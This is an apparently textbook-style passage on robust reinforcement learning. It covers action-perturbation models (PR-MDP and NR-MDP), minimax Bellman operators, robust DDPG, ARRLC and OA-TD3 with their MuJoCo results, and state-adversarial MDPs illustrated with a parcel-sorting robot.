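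An agent can also need randomness in tasks that don't have two equally good extremes. Suppose the robot has to apply a torque close to 0.5 to slot into its dock, with a reward of 1 at exactly 0.5 that falls linearly to 0 at 0.4 and 0.6. At $\alpha=0.2$ the attacker's range is 0.4 wide, so it can always push a fixed torque out of the rewarding zone. An agent that picks uniformly at random among 0.375, 0.5, 0.625, 0.75 and 0.875 gets an average of 0.2 whatever the attacker does, because the five possible blends lie 0.1 apart and their rewards always add up to 1.

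Random policies complicate one guarantee. In the PR-MDP, the worst-case value at a large attack share is also guaranteed at every smaller share. In the NR-MDP, an attacker with a share of 0.3 can imitate one with a share of 0.1 only by moving its own action two thirds of the way towards the agent's. To do that it must know the agent's action, so the imitation works against a deterministic policy but can fail against a random one. For example, if the reward is $-u^2$, a controller that plays −1 or 1 at random gets −1 with no attacker, but its worst case at $\alpha=0.5$ is −0.5, because blending in the attacker's action reduces the effect of an already bad policy. Anyone who tests a random policy at a high attack share should therefore test it at lower shares as well.

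### A minimax problem in every state

The Bellman operator of the NR-MDP is

$$(T_{\mathrm N}V)(s)=\max_{\pi}\min_{\bar\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\;b\sim\bar\pi}\Big[Q_V\big(s,(1-\alpha)a+\alpha b\big)\Big]$$

The function $Q_V$ is the same as in the PR-MDP, where the expression split into one term per player. Here both players' choices enter the same argument of $Q_V$, so in general neither can optimise without considering the other.

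In policy iteration, the agent's turn is the same as in the PR-MDP, but the attacker's turn is harder. The attacker must solve a minimax problem in every state to find the policy that minimizes the value of the agent's best reply, whereas in the PR-MDP it only needs the action with the lowest $Q_V$.

If the attacker instead minimises against the agent's current action, the two can cycle forever, as in the aisle example with $\alpha=0.2$. If the attacker starts at $b=1$, the agent's best reply is 1, which earns a reward of 1. The attacker responds with −1, the agent switches to −1 and earns 1 again, and the attacker returns to 1. An attacker that solves the minimax problem chooses the $b$ that minimises $(0.8+0.2\,|b|)^2$, the agent's reward after its best reply. This immediately gives $b=0$ and the correct value of 0.64.

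Tessler and colleagues state that policy iteration with this minimax step shrinks the error by a factor of $\gamma$ in every round, as the hard version does for the PR-MDP. Each round takes more computation, however. If an engineer rounds the torques to a grid, each state has a table of payoffs that a linear program can solve, but the table grows quickly with the number of motors.

The Frank-Wolfe step is also no longer justified, because Tessler and colleagues find no link between the gradient and the minimax problem. Their neural-network method, which they describe as a heuristic, nevertheless treats both models alike. It trains deterministic policies, although they acknowledge that this is suboptimal for the NR-MDP.

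### When the two action models agree

The difference between the models comes down to where the averaging happens. For one step and a given guess $V$ at later values, the payoffs are

$$\text{PR-MDP:}\;\;(1-\alpha)\,Q_V(s,a)+\alpha\,Q_V(s,b)\qquad\qquad\text{NR-MDP:}\;\;Q_V\big(s,(1-\alpha)a+\alpha b\big)$$

The PR-MDP averages the outcomes of two actions, while the NR-MDP takes the outcome of the average action. These are equal if $Q_V$ is affine in the action, that is, a constant plus a fixed multiple of the action. If the reward and every transition probability are affine in the action, equality holds for every $V$, and the two models are the same game, with the same value and best policies. A deterministic policy is therefore enough in the NR-MDP as well.

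Linear motion is not enough to meet this condition. A robot whose chance of reaching the dock is $0.5+0.4u$ meets it, but a robot whose next position is its old position plus $u$ does not. Blending full left and full right in equal shares leaves the second robot where it is, while replacing one with the other half the time moves it to one side or the other. The two outcomes have the same average position but different probabilities, and they are worth the same only if value changes at a constant rate along the floor.

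If $Q_V$ is convex, curving upwards like $u^2$, its value at the average of the two actions is never above the average of its values at those actions, so the shifting attacker does at least as much harm in that step as the replacing one. If $Q_V$ is concave, curving downwards like $-u^2$, the shifting attacker does at most as much harm. The table gives the one-step values at $\alpha=0.2$ for three simple rewards.

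| Reward | PR-MDP | NR-MDP, deterministic agent | NR-MDP, any agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $u^2$ | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| $-u^2$ | −0.2 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

In the last row, the agent's goal is to stay still, so it plays 0. It loses $\alpha$ on average when an attacker takes over in a fifth of the steps, but only $\alpha^2$ under a steady push of 0.2.

The comparison extends from one step to the whole task if the curvature has the same sign in every state. Let $V_{\mathrm P}$ be the robust value in the PR-MDP, and suppose that $Q_{V_{\mathrm P}}$ is convex in the action in every state. Applying $T_{\mathrm N}$ to $V_{\mathrm P}$ then gives a value function no higher than $V_{\mathrm P}$. Further applications never raise it, and they converge to the robust value of the NR-MDP, so that value is at most $V_{\mathrm P}$. If $Q_{V_{\mathrm P}}$ is instead concave in the action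 in every state, the same argument shows that the robust value of the NR-MDP is at least $V_{\mathrm P}$.

Curvature also determines who may need to act at random. If $Q_V$ is concave in the action, the agent can replace a random choice with its average and do at least as well against every $b$, so a deterministic policy is enough, but the attacker may need to randomize. For example, with the reward $-u^2$ and $\alpha=0.2$, the agent can cancel an attacker that always plays 1 by playing −0.25. If the attacker instead plays −1 or 1 with equal probability, the agent's best expected reward falls from 0 to −0.04. If $Q_V$ is convex, a deterministic attacker is enough and the agent may need to randomize.

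Real tasks are rarely convex or concave throughout, so the size of the safety margin is a better guide. Suppose a robot tips over at any torque below −0.9. At $\alpha=0.2$, a shifting attacker can't tip it as long as the controller outputs a torque above −0.875, but a replacing attacker tips it whenever it gets control. In the docking task, the shifting attacker does more harm. It spoils every attempt by a deterministic controller, while the replacing attacker spoils a fifth of the attempts. So an agent that is robust in one model may be fragile in the other.

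### Training with Langevin dynamics

Most neural-network methods for continuous control adjust a single set of parameters by following a gradient. In the aisle example, this leads the agent to play 1 and the attacker to play −1, and both stop there. The agent would earn the full reward if it jumped to −1, but every small step in that direction lowers its reward, so its reward stays at 0.36.

Kamalaruban and colleagues propose that each player should look for a probability distribution over network parameters instead of one best set. If $J(\theta,\omega)$ is the agent's return with agent parameters $\theta$ and attacker parameters $\omega$, the problem becomes

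$$\max_{p}\min_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}\,\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim q}\big[J(\theta,\omega)\big]$$

A solution is a mixed Nash equilibrium, in which both players randomise over whole policies. In the aisle example, a mixture with half its weight on networks that play −1 and half on networks that play 1 would earn 0.64.

To approximate such a distribution, they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to every gradient step:

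$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta}J+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\epsilon\,\xi,\qquad \omega\leftarrow\omega-\eta\,\nabla_{\omega}J+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\epsilon\,\xi'$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\epsilon$ sets the amount of noise, and $\xi$ and $\xi'$ are fresh draws from a normal distribution. In each round, both players take several such steps, with the opponent's parameters held fixed. The learner keeps a running average of the parameters it visits and starts the next round close to that average.

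The noise helps the players leave points where both gradients are zero but which are not equilibria. In one of the paper's examples, the agent picks $\theta$ to maximise $\theta^2\omega^2-\theta\omega$ and the attacker picks $\omega$ to minimise it. The equilibrium is at $(0,0)$, with a value of 0. At $\theta=1$ and $\omega=0.5$ both gradients are zero and the agent gets −0.25, although it could get 0 by switching to $\theta=0$. The same problem occurs everywhere on the curve $\theta\omega=0.5$, and Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient play ends on this curve whenever it starts with $\theta\omega$ above 0.5. They also prove that with noise, the expected value of $\theta\omega$ falls below 0.5 after two steps. But that proof sets $\epsilon$ to 1, while the simulations use 0.01 and 50 steps per round, so it doesn't fully explain why the players escape the curve in the plots.

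In their main experiments, Kamalaruban and colleagues combined the Langevin method with DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains a deterministic policy for continuous actions. They trained agents in the NR-MDP with $\alpha=0.1$ on eight simulated robots, for 500,000 steps and with five random seeds per task. They compared the method with the gradient training of Tessler and colleagues and with a variant that has a look-ahead step. The main tests changed the robots' mass or friction, with no attacker present. They report that the Langevin agents were more robust than those trained with either alternative, and that they learned to balance an inverted pendulum, where the earlier method had failed. A version built on TD3, a successor to DDPG, also beat a popular non-robust algorithm on every task except Walker.

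The comparison favours the Langevin method because it was tuned over 24 combinations of noise settings on each task, while each alternative was tuned over six settings. It also makes up to 15 gradient steps per round late in training, while the others make one.

In a further experiment with no attacker ($\alpha=0$) and one gradient step per round, the Langevin agent still did better than both robust and non-robust alternatives. At least part of the improvement therefore seems to come from noise in the parameters rather than from preparing for an opponent.

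The method also doesn't give the agent the randomness that the aisle example calls for. Training searches for a distribution over parameters but returns only the last set, which defines a deterministic policy. In the aisle, that policy would still earn at most 0.36 against the worst attacker. A designer could keep many sets of parameters and draw one at random at each step, but the published algorithm doesn't do this. Kamalaruban and colleagues explicitly claim a more stable way to train, not a better solution concept.

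Later theory comes closer to finding the distribution itself. *Symmetric Mean-field Langevin Dynamics for Distributional Minimax Problems* (2023) proves that two Langevin methods converge to the mixed equilibrium, and analyses the error from representing each player's distribution by a finite number of particles. It also gives a two-step scheme for zero-sum Markov games, which include the NR-MDP. The scheme finds the equilibrium of a regularised game, which may differ somewhat from that of the original game.

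## Training against action attacks and what the tests found

Tessler and colleagues built action-robust DDPG, a gradient method, to apply soft policy iteration to simulated robots. The robots' states and actions are continuous and don't fit in a table, so it uses neural networks instead. Kamalaruban and colleagues tried to improve the method with Langevin noise.

### Action-robust DDPG

Ordinary DDPG trains two networks. The critic estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the current policy afterwards. The actor maps each state to a single action, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the critic's estimate. A replay buffer stores every step the agent takes, and both networks learn from random samples from it.

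The robust version adds a third network, the attacker, which also maps each state to a single action. There is still only one critic, and it estimates the return that the agent and the attacker produce together. Training repeats four steps:

1. The actor proposes an action $a$ and the attacker proposes $b$. In the PR-MDP, the simulator executes $b$ with probability $\alpha$ and $a$ otherwise. In the NR-MDP, it executes the blend $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha b$. Exploration noise may come on top.
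2. The buffer stores the state, the executed action, the reward and the next state.
3. On a random batch from the buffer, the actor takes a gradient step towards higher critic values, and the critic takes a step towards its targets. This happens $N$ times.
4. The attacker then takes one gradient step towards lower critic values.

After a step that earns reward $r$ and leads to $s'$, the critic's target is

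$$\text{PR-MDP:}\;\; r+\gamma\big[(1-\alpha)\,Q(s',\mu(s'))+\alpha\,Q(s',\bar\mu(s'))\big]$$

$$\text{NR-MDP:}\;\; r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',(1-\alpha)\mu(s')+\alpha\bar\mu(s')\big)$$

where $\mu$ is the actor and $\bar\mu$ the attacker. The first target is the one Klima and colleagues used for Q-learning, except that the two networks stand in for the maximum and the minimum, which are hard to find when there are infinitely many actions. Slowly updated copies of the networks supply the values at $s'$, which keeps the target from moving too fast. The published pseudocode leaves the critic's own estimate out of the squared error, so anyone implementing the method should check it against standard DDPG.

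The gradients of the return $J$ with respect to the actor's parameters $\theta$ and the attacker's parameters $\bar\theta$ are

$$\nabla_{\theta}J=(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\theta}\mu_{\theta}(s)\,\nabla_{a}Q(s,a)\big],\qquad \nabla_{\bar\theta}J=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\bar\theta}\bar\mu_{\bar\theta}(s)\,\nabla_{a}Q(s,a)\big]$$

In the PR-MDP, each player uses the slope of $Q$ at its own action. The attacker influences the actor only through the critic's values, as in the split Bellman equation. In the NR-MDP, both players use the slope at the blended action, so each player's update depends on the other's current action.

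Because of the weights, each attacker step is a ninth as long as an actor step when $\alpha=0.1$ and the slopes are equal. With $N=10$, the actor also takes ten steps for each of the attacker's.

### Where practice departs from the theory

Soft policy iteration solves the agent's whole problem before updating the attacker. Action-robust DDPG only approximates this with its $N$ gradient steps, because it is hard to tell when a network has converged.

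The attacker's update also differs from the one in the proof, where each new attacker is a random mixture of the old one and the best reply. A network that outputs one action per state can't represent such a mixture, so a gradient step moves that one action instead. The convergence proof therefore doesn't cover the algorithm that produced the results, even for the PR-MDP, where deterministic policies are optimal. The mismatch is greater for the NR-MDP, where the best policy may be random, as in the aisle example, but the actor is deterministic.

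The same caveat applies to later uses. *Neetyabhas* (2026), a framework for choosing public policies in simulated populations, trains policymakers with DDPG and TD3 in the NR-MDP. The attacker represents people who defy the policymaker's directive, for example by breaking a lockdown. Blending the two sides' actions describes this reasonably well if only average behaviour matters. The paper notes that no theoretical bounds exist for its neural-network implementation.

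### Tuning on the Hopper

Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robot control research. They first tuned the method on Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward, trying attack shares of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, and 2, 5, 10 or 20 actor steps per attacker step. They also compared three ways of exploring: no added noise, gradually drifting noise on the action (Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise), and noise on the network's parameters.

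Each configuration was trained with five random seeds, and the final policy was run for 100 episodes with no attacker present. In these runs, the robot's mass was varied over a range of values not used in training. The baseline was ordinary DDPG with parameter noise, the strongest non-robust variant found.

In the PR-MDP, returns were highest for $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15 and fell off on either side. A very small $\alpha$ barely changes the training problem, while a large one can make the task too hard to learn. The later tests used $\alpha=0.1$, parameter noise and ten actor steps per attacker step. Some configurations with drifting noise scored higher, but parameter noise gave steadier results, which were considered more likely to carry over to other robots.

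The PR-MDP agent also beat the baseline when it had no exploration noise. The attacker's interruptions apparently took the robot to enough unfamiliar states to replace deliberate exploration.

The NR-MDP agents often did about as well, but small changes in the settings could change their performance radically. Tessler and colleagues picked $\alpha=0.1$, drifting noise and one actor step per attacker step, although that ratio is missing from their list of tested values. They concluded that their gradient method is more stable for the PR-MDP. A plausible reason is that the NR-MDP attacker should, in theory, solve a minimax problem in every state, but it takes a plain gradient step instead. However, the two models also differ in how far the attacker can change each action, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

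### Other robots, and a failure

The method was then tested on other MuJoCo tasks with the same settings. On most of them, both kinds of robust agent beat the baseline, with or without disturbances to the robot. The PR-MDP agent did better than the NR-MDP agent on Hopper, but the order varied on the other tasks. The other tasks are better evidence than Hopper, because the Hopper tests with changed masses were also used to choose the settings.

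The higher return in undisturbed tasks was a surprise, because a robust policy normally gets a lower return when there is no attacker, like the robot that takes the detour in the ledge example. Tessler and colleagues suggest that training against an attacker acts as a regulariser, which keeps a network from fitting the details of its training too closely. The ledge example assumes that the agent finds the optimal policy whether or not it trains against an attacker. DDPG often doesn't, so a training method that helps it learn can raise its return by more than caution lowers it.

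The exception was InvertedPendulum, where the robot must balance a pole on a cart and the PR-MDP agent did worse than ordinary DDPG. Tessler and colleagues offer two explanations: they had tuned the settings on a different robot, and a strong attacker can knock the pole over so often that the agent never learns to balance it. The second problem applies generally to training against an attacker from the start, because the agent has to be competent before it can learn anything useful from being disturbed.

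Tessler and colleagues also tested whether the attacker has to interfere while the agent collects data, as it did in the main experiments. In an off-policy variant, the agent acted alone during data collection, and the attacker appeared only in the gradient updates. A real robot could train this way without anyone deliberately disturbing it. The variant kept most of the improvement for the NR-MDP but lost most of it for the PR-MDP, so the PR-MDP agent seems to need both the modified updates and the experience of having its actions replaced. The difference may arise because a blend at $\alpha=0.1$ stays close to the agent's own action, while a replacement can lead to states that the agent would otherwise never visit, but they did not test this explanation.

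A last experiment reversed the ratio and gave the attacker many steps for each of the agent's. In theory, the order of maximising and minimising makes no difference in the PR-MDP, but may matter for deterministic policies in the NR-MDP. In practice, the stronger attacker lowered performance, contrary to the theory for the PR-MDP. Total training time was the same, so the agent got fewer updates, which alone could explain the drop. The paper's other explanation is that a fast-learning attacker may push the agent into a poor solution early on.

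These tests changed the robot's mass or, with a given probability, replaced the agent's action with a random one. None of them tested the finished agent against a trained attacker. Random replacement is a PR-MDP whose attacker ignores the state, one of the mildest opponents the agent trained for. A changed mass may fall outside the model's uncertainty set. The experiments are therefore good evidence that action-robust training helps with misjudged physics and random faults, but they don't measure the worst-case return that defines either model.

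### Learning a PR-MDP from samples

*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* works out how many episodes an agent needs to learn a nearly optimal robust policy in a PR-MDP with finitely many states and actions. The agent starts without knowing the transition probabilities or rewards. It plays $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting.

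The paper measures learning by regret, the total shortfall in worst-case value over all episodes:

$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(V^{*}_{\alpha}(s_1)-V^{\pi_k}_{\alpha}(s_1)\Big)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the learner's policy in episode $k$. The algorithm, Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Certificates (ARRLC), extends a non-robust one called ORLC. It keeps an upper and a lower estimate of every action's value and updates them backwards from the last step of the episode:

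$$\overline Q(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\overline V(s')+\beta(s,a)$$

$$\underline Q(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\underline V(s')-\beta(s,a)$$

The hats mark averages over the data so far, and $\beta$ is a safety margin that shrinks as the learner tries the action more often. Each estimate stays within the range of possible returns.

In state $s$, the agent picks the action $a$ with the highest upper estimate $\overline Q$, and the simulated attacker picks the action $b$ with the lowest lower estimate $\underline Q$. Each is optimistic about its own goal. An untried action has the highest possible upper estimate and a lower estimate of zero, so both players favor it. The state's upper value is $(1-\alpha)\overline Q(s,a)+\alpha\overline Q(s,b)$, and its lower value uses $\underline Q$ in the same way. In the next episode, the attacker's action replaces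 the agent's with probability $\alpha$, and the new data refine the estimates.

ARRLC's certificate is the interval between the lower and upper values at the initial state. With high probability, this interval contains both the optimal robust value and the value of the current policy. If it runs from 61 to 64, the policy will collect at least 61 on average against the worst PR-MDP attacker, and no other policy can guarantee more than 64. ARRLC returns the policy with the narrowest interval. Action-robust DDPG provides no such certificate because its critic's estimate has no error bound.

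For $S$ states and $A$ actions, and ignoring logarithms, the regret is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{SAH^3K}+S^2AH^3$$

Finding a policy within $\epsilon$ of the optimum takes on the order of $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes when $\epsilon$ is at most $H/S$. The proof adds up the widths of the certificates. These widths come from the margins $\beta$ and from randomness in who controls each step and which state follows. The margins also have to cover the error that arises because the simulated attacker isn't the true worst attacker while the estimates are still wrong.

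General methods for zero-sum games could also learn a PR-MDP, but the bounds the paper cites for two of them are larger by a factor of $A$ or $H^2$. With ten actions, a factor of $A$ means ten times as many episodes. The paper's bound is smaller because the value of an action in a PR-MDP doesn't depend on the opponent's choice in the same step.

The paper calls the bounds minimax optimal, meaning that no algorithm can improve on them by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case. Its argument is that the PR-MDP with $\alpha=0$ is an ordinary MDP, for which matching lower bounds exist. This establishes optimality for an algorithm that has to work for every $\alpha$, but not for a particular positive $\alpha$. At $\alpha=1$, for example, all policies have the same value and the regret is zero, so the problem must get easier somewhere between $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=1$.

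The bounds describe how the number of episodes needed grows, but they are a poor guide to how many a particular task will take. For a grid with 48 cells, four actions and 100 steps per episode, $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ is 48 million episodes at $\epsilon=2$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

A second algorithm, AR-UCBH, does not estimate the transition probabilities and updates only the values of the actions it has just taken. This makes learning slower and less stable, so AR-UCBH keeps its old choice in a state unless the new one has a better lower estimate. Its regret bound has $H^5$ instead of $H^3$ under the square root, which makes the bound $H$ times larger.

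### Tests on a cliff and a pendulum

The paper's tests of ARRLC used two small problems. In Cliff Walking, a player crosses a grid of 4 by 12 cells, with the start and the goal at opposite ends of a cliff. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and stepping off the cliff carries a penalty of 100 and sends the player back to the start. The other problem was the inverted pendulum on which action-robust DDPG had failed.

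ARRLC trained with $\alpha=0.2$. In the tests, a random or fixed action replaced the agent's action with varying probability. The fixed action was a step down towards the cliff in the first problem and a push of 0.5 newtons to the left in the second. Averaged over 100 runs, ARRLC collected much more reward overall than non-robust ORLC. It also converged faster than the Q-learning method of Klima and colleagues, which has no bound on the number of samples it needs.

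Only the cliff test comes close to the worst case, because a step down is about the most harmful move for a player at the edge. A constant push to the left is a weak attack on a pendulum, because it helps to balance the pole whenever the pole leans left. A real opponent would watch the pole and push the cart in the direction opposite to its lean.

### A critic that expects more attacks

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) adds a second critic, $Q_{\text{adv}}$, instead of an attacker network. This critic estimates the return under continued attack. Training an attacker network takes extra samples, and finding the worst attacker for a given policy is itself a full reinforcement learning problem. The assumed attacker is the symmetric one described earlier, which adds a shift $\delta$ of at most $\epsilon$ to each component of the action.

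The second critic learns from the equation

$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q_{\text{adv}}(s',a'+\delta)\big]\Big]$$

Repeated application shrinks the error by a factor of $\gamma$ each time and converges to the policy's value against its worst attacker.

An ordinary critic would miss attacks that take several steps. Suppose one push brings the warehouse robot to the edge of a loading ramp and a second one tips it over. The ordinary critic's estimate treats the first push as harmless because it is calculated as if the robot will be free to steer back. $Q_{\text{adv}}$ includes the effect of the second push in the value of the first.

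To improve the policy, the method chooses actions that maximise the lowest $Q_{\text{adv}}$ the attacker can force. The paper proves that this never makes the worst case worse. It also claims that the policy converges to the optimal one, but the last step of that proof swaps the order of the maximum and the minimum, which isn't valid for deterministic policies. With a reward of $u^2$ and $\epsilon=0.2$, as in the aisle example, one order gives 0.64 and the other gives 1. Without the swap, the argument still shows convergence, but only to the best policy among those the algorithm searches. Deterministic policies have the same limitation in the NR-MDP.

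The paper adds the second critic to two standard algorithms, TD3, which has a deterministic policy, and PPO, which has a stochastic one. The robust versions, OA-TD3 and OA-PPO, approximate the worst shift with 15 to 20 small gradient descent steps on $Q_{\text{adv}}$. Both collect their training data without an attack, like the off-policy variant of action-robust DDPG.

The OA-TD3 policy maximises a weighted sum of the natural and the attacked return:

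$$\omega\,Q(s,\mu(s))+(1-\omega)\,Q_{\text{adv}}(s,\mu(s)+\delta^{*})$$

Here $\delta^{*}$ is the worst shift found, and $\omega$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. In action-robust DDPG, $\alpha$ sets both the strength of the attack and the degree of caution. The separate weight $\omega$ lets a designer prepare for strong attacks without treating them as certain.

When the gradients of the two terms conflict, OA-TD3 removes from each gradient the part that works against the other. Suppose the gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,1)$. Their plain average, $(0,0.5)$, does not improve the first term. After the correction, the gradients become $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(0,1)$. Their average, $(0.25,0.75)$, improves the first term and improves the second as much as the plain average does.

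Robust training takes longer. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, TD3 took 1.87 hours to train. OA-TD3 took 5.41 hours for the same number of steps, mainly because it also had to search for the worst shift. However, OA-TD3 learned more per step and matched TD3's final natural return after 2.70 hours.

### Results against a trained attacker

The tests used four attacks. Two are random. One draws a shift uniformly from the allowed range, and the other always uses the maximum size with a random sign. The Min-Q attack picks the shift that gives the lowest value under an ordinary critic. The strongest attack, Min-OA-Q, uses a version of $Q_{\text{adv}}$ trained separately on each policy it attacks.

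The baselines for OA-TD3 included ordinary TD3, TD3 trained with random noise on its actions, and agents trained in the PR-MDP and NR-MDP as Tessler and colleagues recommend. Each method was run with at least ten seeds. The table gives average returns without an attack and under Min-OA-Q.

| Robot | Attack | TD3 | TD3 with noise | PR-/NR-MDP training | OA-TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | None | 5,548 | 5,330 | 705 | 6,228 |
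| Ant | Min-OA-Q | 719 | 2,130 | 56 | 2,853 |
| Walker2d | None | 3,953 | 3,830 | 2,616 | 4,725 |
| Walker2d | Min-OA-Q | 740 | 1,064 | 1,070 | 1,172 |
| Hopper | None | 3,155 | 2,887 | 2,865 | 3,618 |
| Hopper | Min-OA-Q | 621 | 778 | 806 | 914 |
| HalfCheetah | None | 9,745 | 11,167 | 1,461 | 12,088 |
| HalfCheetah | Min-OA-Q | 2,941 | 2,902 | 676 | 3,228 |

OA-TD3 has the highest average in every row, and its natural return is higher than TD3's on all four robots. Its advantage under the strongest attack is less certain. On Walker2d, it scored 1,172 ± 317, which is not clearly different from the 1,070 ± 229 scored by the agents trained in the two action models. The gains are more convincing under Min-Q, where OA-TD3 scored 4,006 on Walker2d and TD3 scored 1,938.

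OA-PPO shows a similar pattern. The paper highlights a gain of 36.8% over the best baseline under Min-OA-Q on Walker2d, from 1,415 to 1,936, but the standard errors are 356 and 381. The evidence from Hopper is firmer, at 2,575 ± 144 against 1,852 ± 169. The baseline in both comparisons is a version of OA-PPO with an ordinary critic in place of $Q_{\text{adv}}$, so the Hopper result also supports the idea that a critic should account for further attacks. Removing the correction for conflicting gradients reduced OA-TD3's return on Hopper under Min-Q from 2,554 to 1,025.

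The column for PR- and NR-MDP training gives the better of the two agents for each robot and attack, which favours these older methods. But their settings came from the 2019 paper, which had tuned them on Hopper, while the new method's settings varied by task. The older methods also withstood attacks best on Hopper, where the better agent scored 2,381 under Min-Q, more than twice TD3's 1,110. The attacks were also stronger than those the NR-MDP agent had trained for. At $\epsilon=0.2$, the value used on Walker2d, the attacker's range of executed actions is twice as wide as in the NR-MDP with $\alpha=0.1$.

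Even so, an agent with a natural return of 705 on Ant, where TD3 gets 5,548, barely learned the task. This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 finding that action-robust training usually improves undisturbed performance. The 2019 baseline was ordinary DDPG, which is older and less stable than TD3, so part of that improvement may have come from stabilising DDPG.

The later results also show that testing with random noise alone can miss an agent's vulnerability to deliberate attacks. On Walker2d with $\epsilon=0.2$, uniform random shifts lowered ordinary TD3's return by less than 1%, from 3,953 to 3,925, while Min-OA-Q shifts of the same maximum size lowered it by 81%.

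The robust agent is also vulnerable. The next table shows the returns on Walker2d of OA-TD3, trained with $\epsilon=0.2$, at different attack strengths.

| ε in the test | TD3, random | OA-TD3, random | TD3, Min-OA-Q | OA-TD3, Min-OA-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,947 | 4,755 | 2,492 | 4,099 |
| 0.2 | 3,925 | 4,713 | 740 | 1,172 |
| 0.3 | 3,764 | 4,547 | 359 | 827 |
| 0.4 | 3,465 | 4,463 | 95 | 351 |

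Under the strongest attack, OA-TD3 keeps 87% of its natural return at half the training strength but only 25% at the full training strength. The true worst case may be lower still, because Min-OA-Q relies on an approximate critic and a short search for each shift, so it could miss more damaging shifts.

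## Attacks that falsify the observed state

In both action models, the agent always observes the true state. In the SA-MDP, the motors carry out the controller's commands exactly, but the controller may receive a false position reading.

An SA-MDP is an ordinary MDP with a perturbation set $B(s)$ for every state. Each step has four parts:

1. The environment is in the true state $s$, which the attacker sees.
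2. The attacker picks a state $\hat s=\nu(s)$ from $B(s)$ and shows it to the agent.
3. The agent, which sees only $\hat s$, draws an action $a$ from $\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)$.
4. The agent collects $R(s,a)$, and the next state comes from $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$.

The false state matters only in the third part. The reward and the next state both depend on the true one. The value of a policy $\pi$ under an attacker $\nu$, and its value under the worst attacker, are

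$$V^{\pi,\nu}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^tR(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\;a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s_t))\Big],\qquad V^{\pi}_{B}(s)=\min_{\nu}V^{\pi,\nu}(s)$$

where the minimum covers every attacker that stays within the perturbation sets.

Zhang and colleagues treat $B(s)$ as a task-specific set of neighbouring states, such as all the states within a sensor's margin of error. A common choice is a ball whose radius is the budget $\epsilon$, which usually means that the attacker may shift every reading by up to $\epsilon$. A larger ball contains the smaller ones and the true state, so a policy's worst-case value at one budget is a lower bound on its value at every smaller budget and without an attack. Unlike in the NR-MDP, this also holds for stochastic policies.

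If the attacker may show the agent any state, the agent can ignore its observations without worsening its worst case. For any policy and any observation $\hat s_0$, a second policy can always act as the first does on $\hat s_0$. The attacker could force the same behaviour on the first policy by showing $\hat s_0$ at every step, so the second policy's worst case is at least as good in every state. A useful model must therefore limit what the attacker may show.

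### A parcel sorter with a false scanner

A robot takes parcels off a belt one at a time. Each parcel is fragile or sturdy with equal probability, whatever the robot did before. Fragile parcels belong on a shelf and sturdy ones in a chute. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each parcel it puts in the right place and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$. It relies on a scanner to tell the parcels apart, and an attacker can make the scanner show a fragile parcel as sturdy or a sturdy one as fragile.

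The table gives the value of six policies, first when the current parcel is fragile and then when it is sturdy.

| Policy | No attack: fragile, sturdy | Worst attack: fragile, sturdy |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the scanner | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Follow the scanner 80% of the time | 8, 8 | 2, 2 |
| Toss a fair coin | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Always use the shelf | 5.5, 4.5 | 5.5, 4.5 |
| Always use the chute | 4.5, 5.5 | 4.5, 5.5 |
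| Do the opposite of the scanner | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without an attack, a robot that trusts the scanner is right every time and gets a total of $1/(1-0.9)=10$. The attacker reduces this to 0 by swapping every label. A robot that always uses the shelf ignores the scanner, so the attacker can't affect it. If the current parcel is fragile, this robot gets 1 point now and an average of half a point for each later parcel, for a total of $1+0.9\times5=5.5$. If the current parcel is sturdy, the robot gets $0+0.9\times5=4.5$.

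Compared with the coin toss, the robot that follows the scanner 80% of the time gains 3 when the scanner reports the true state and loses 3 when an attacker controls it.

### Why existing models do not fit

In a robust MDP, nature changes what the actions do. It might weaken the robot's gripper so that parcels sometimes fall, but the robot would still know which ones were fragile. In the SA-MDP, the gripper works normally, but the robot observes $\nu(s)$ instead of the true state $s$. It therefore acts as if it had a different policy, $\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s))$, in the original MDP.

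For a fixed policy $\pi$, the deception can be described as a change in the transitions. By choosing $\hat s$, the attacker selects one of the distributions $\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ and the corresponding reward. These options depend on the policy, and a policy that ignores its input leaves the attacker only one option in each state. In a robust MDP, by contrast, the uncertainty set is fixed before the agent chooses a policy.

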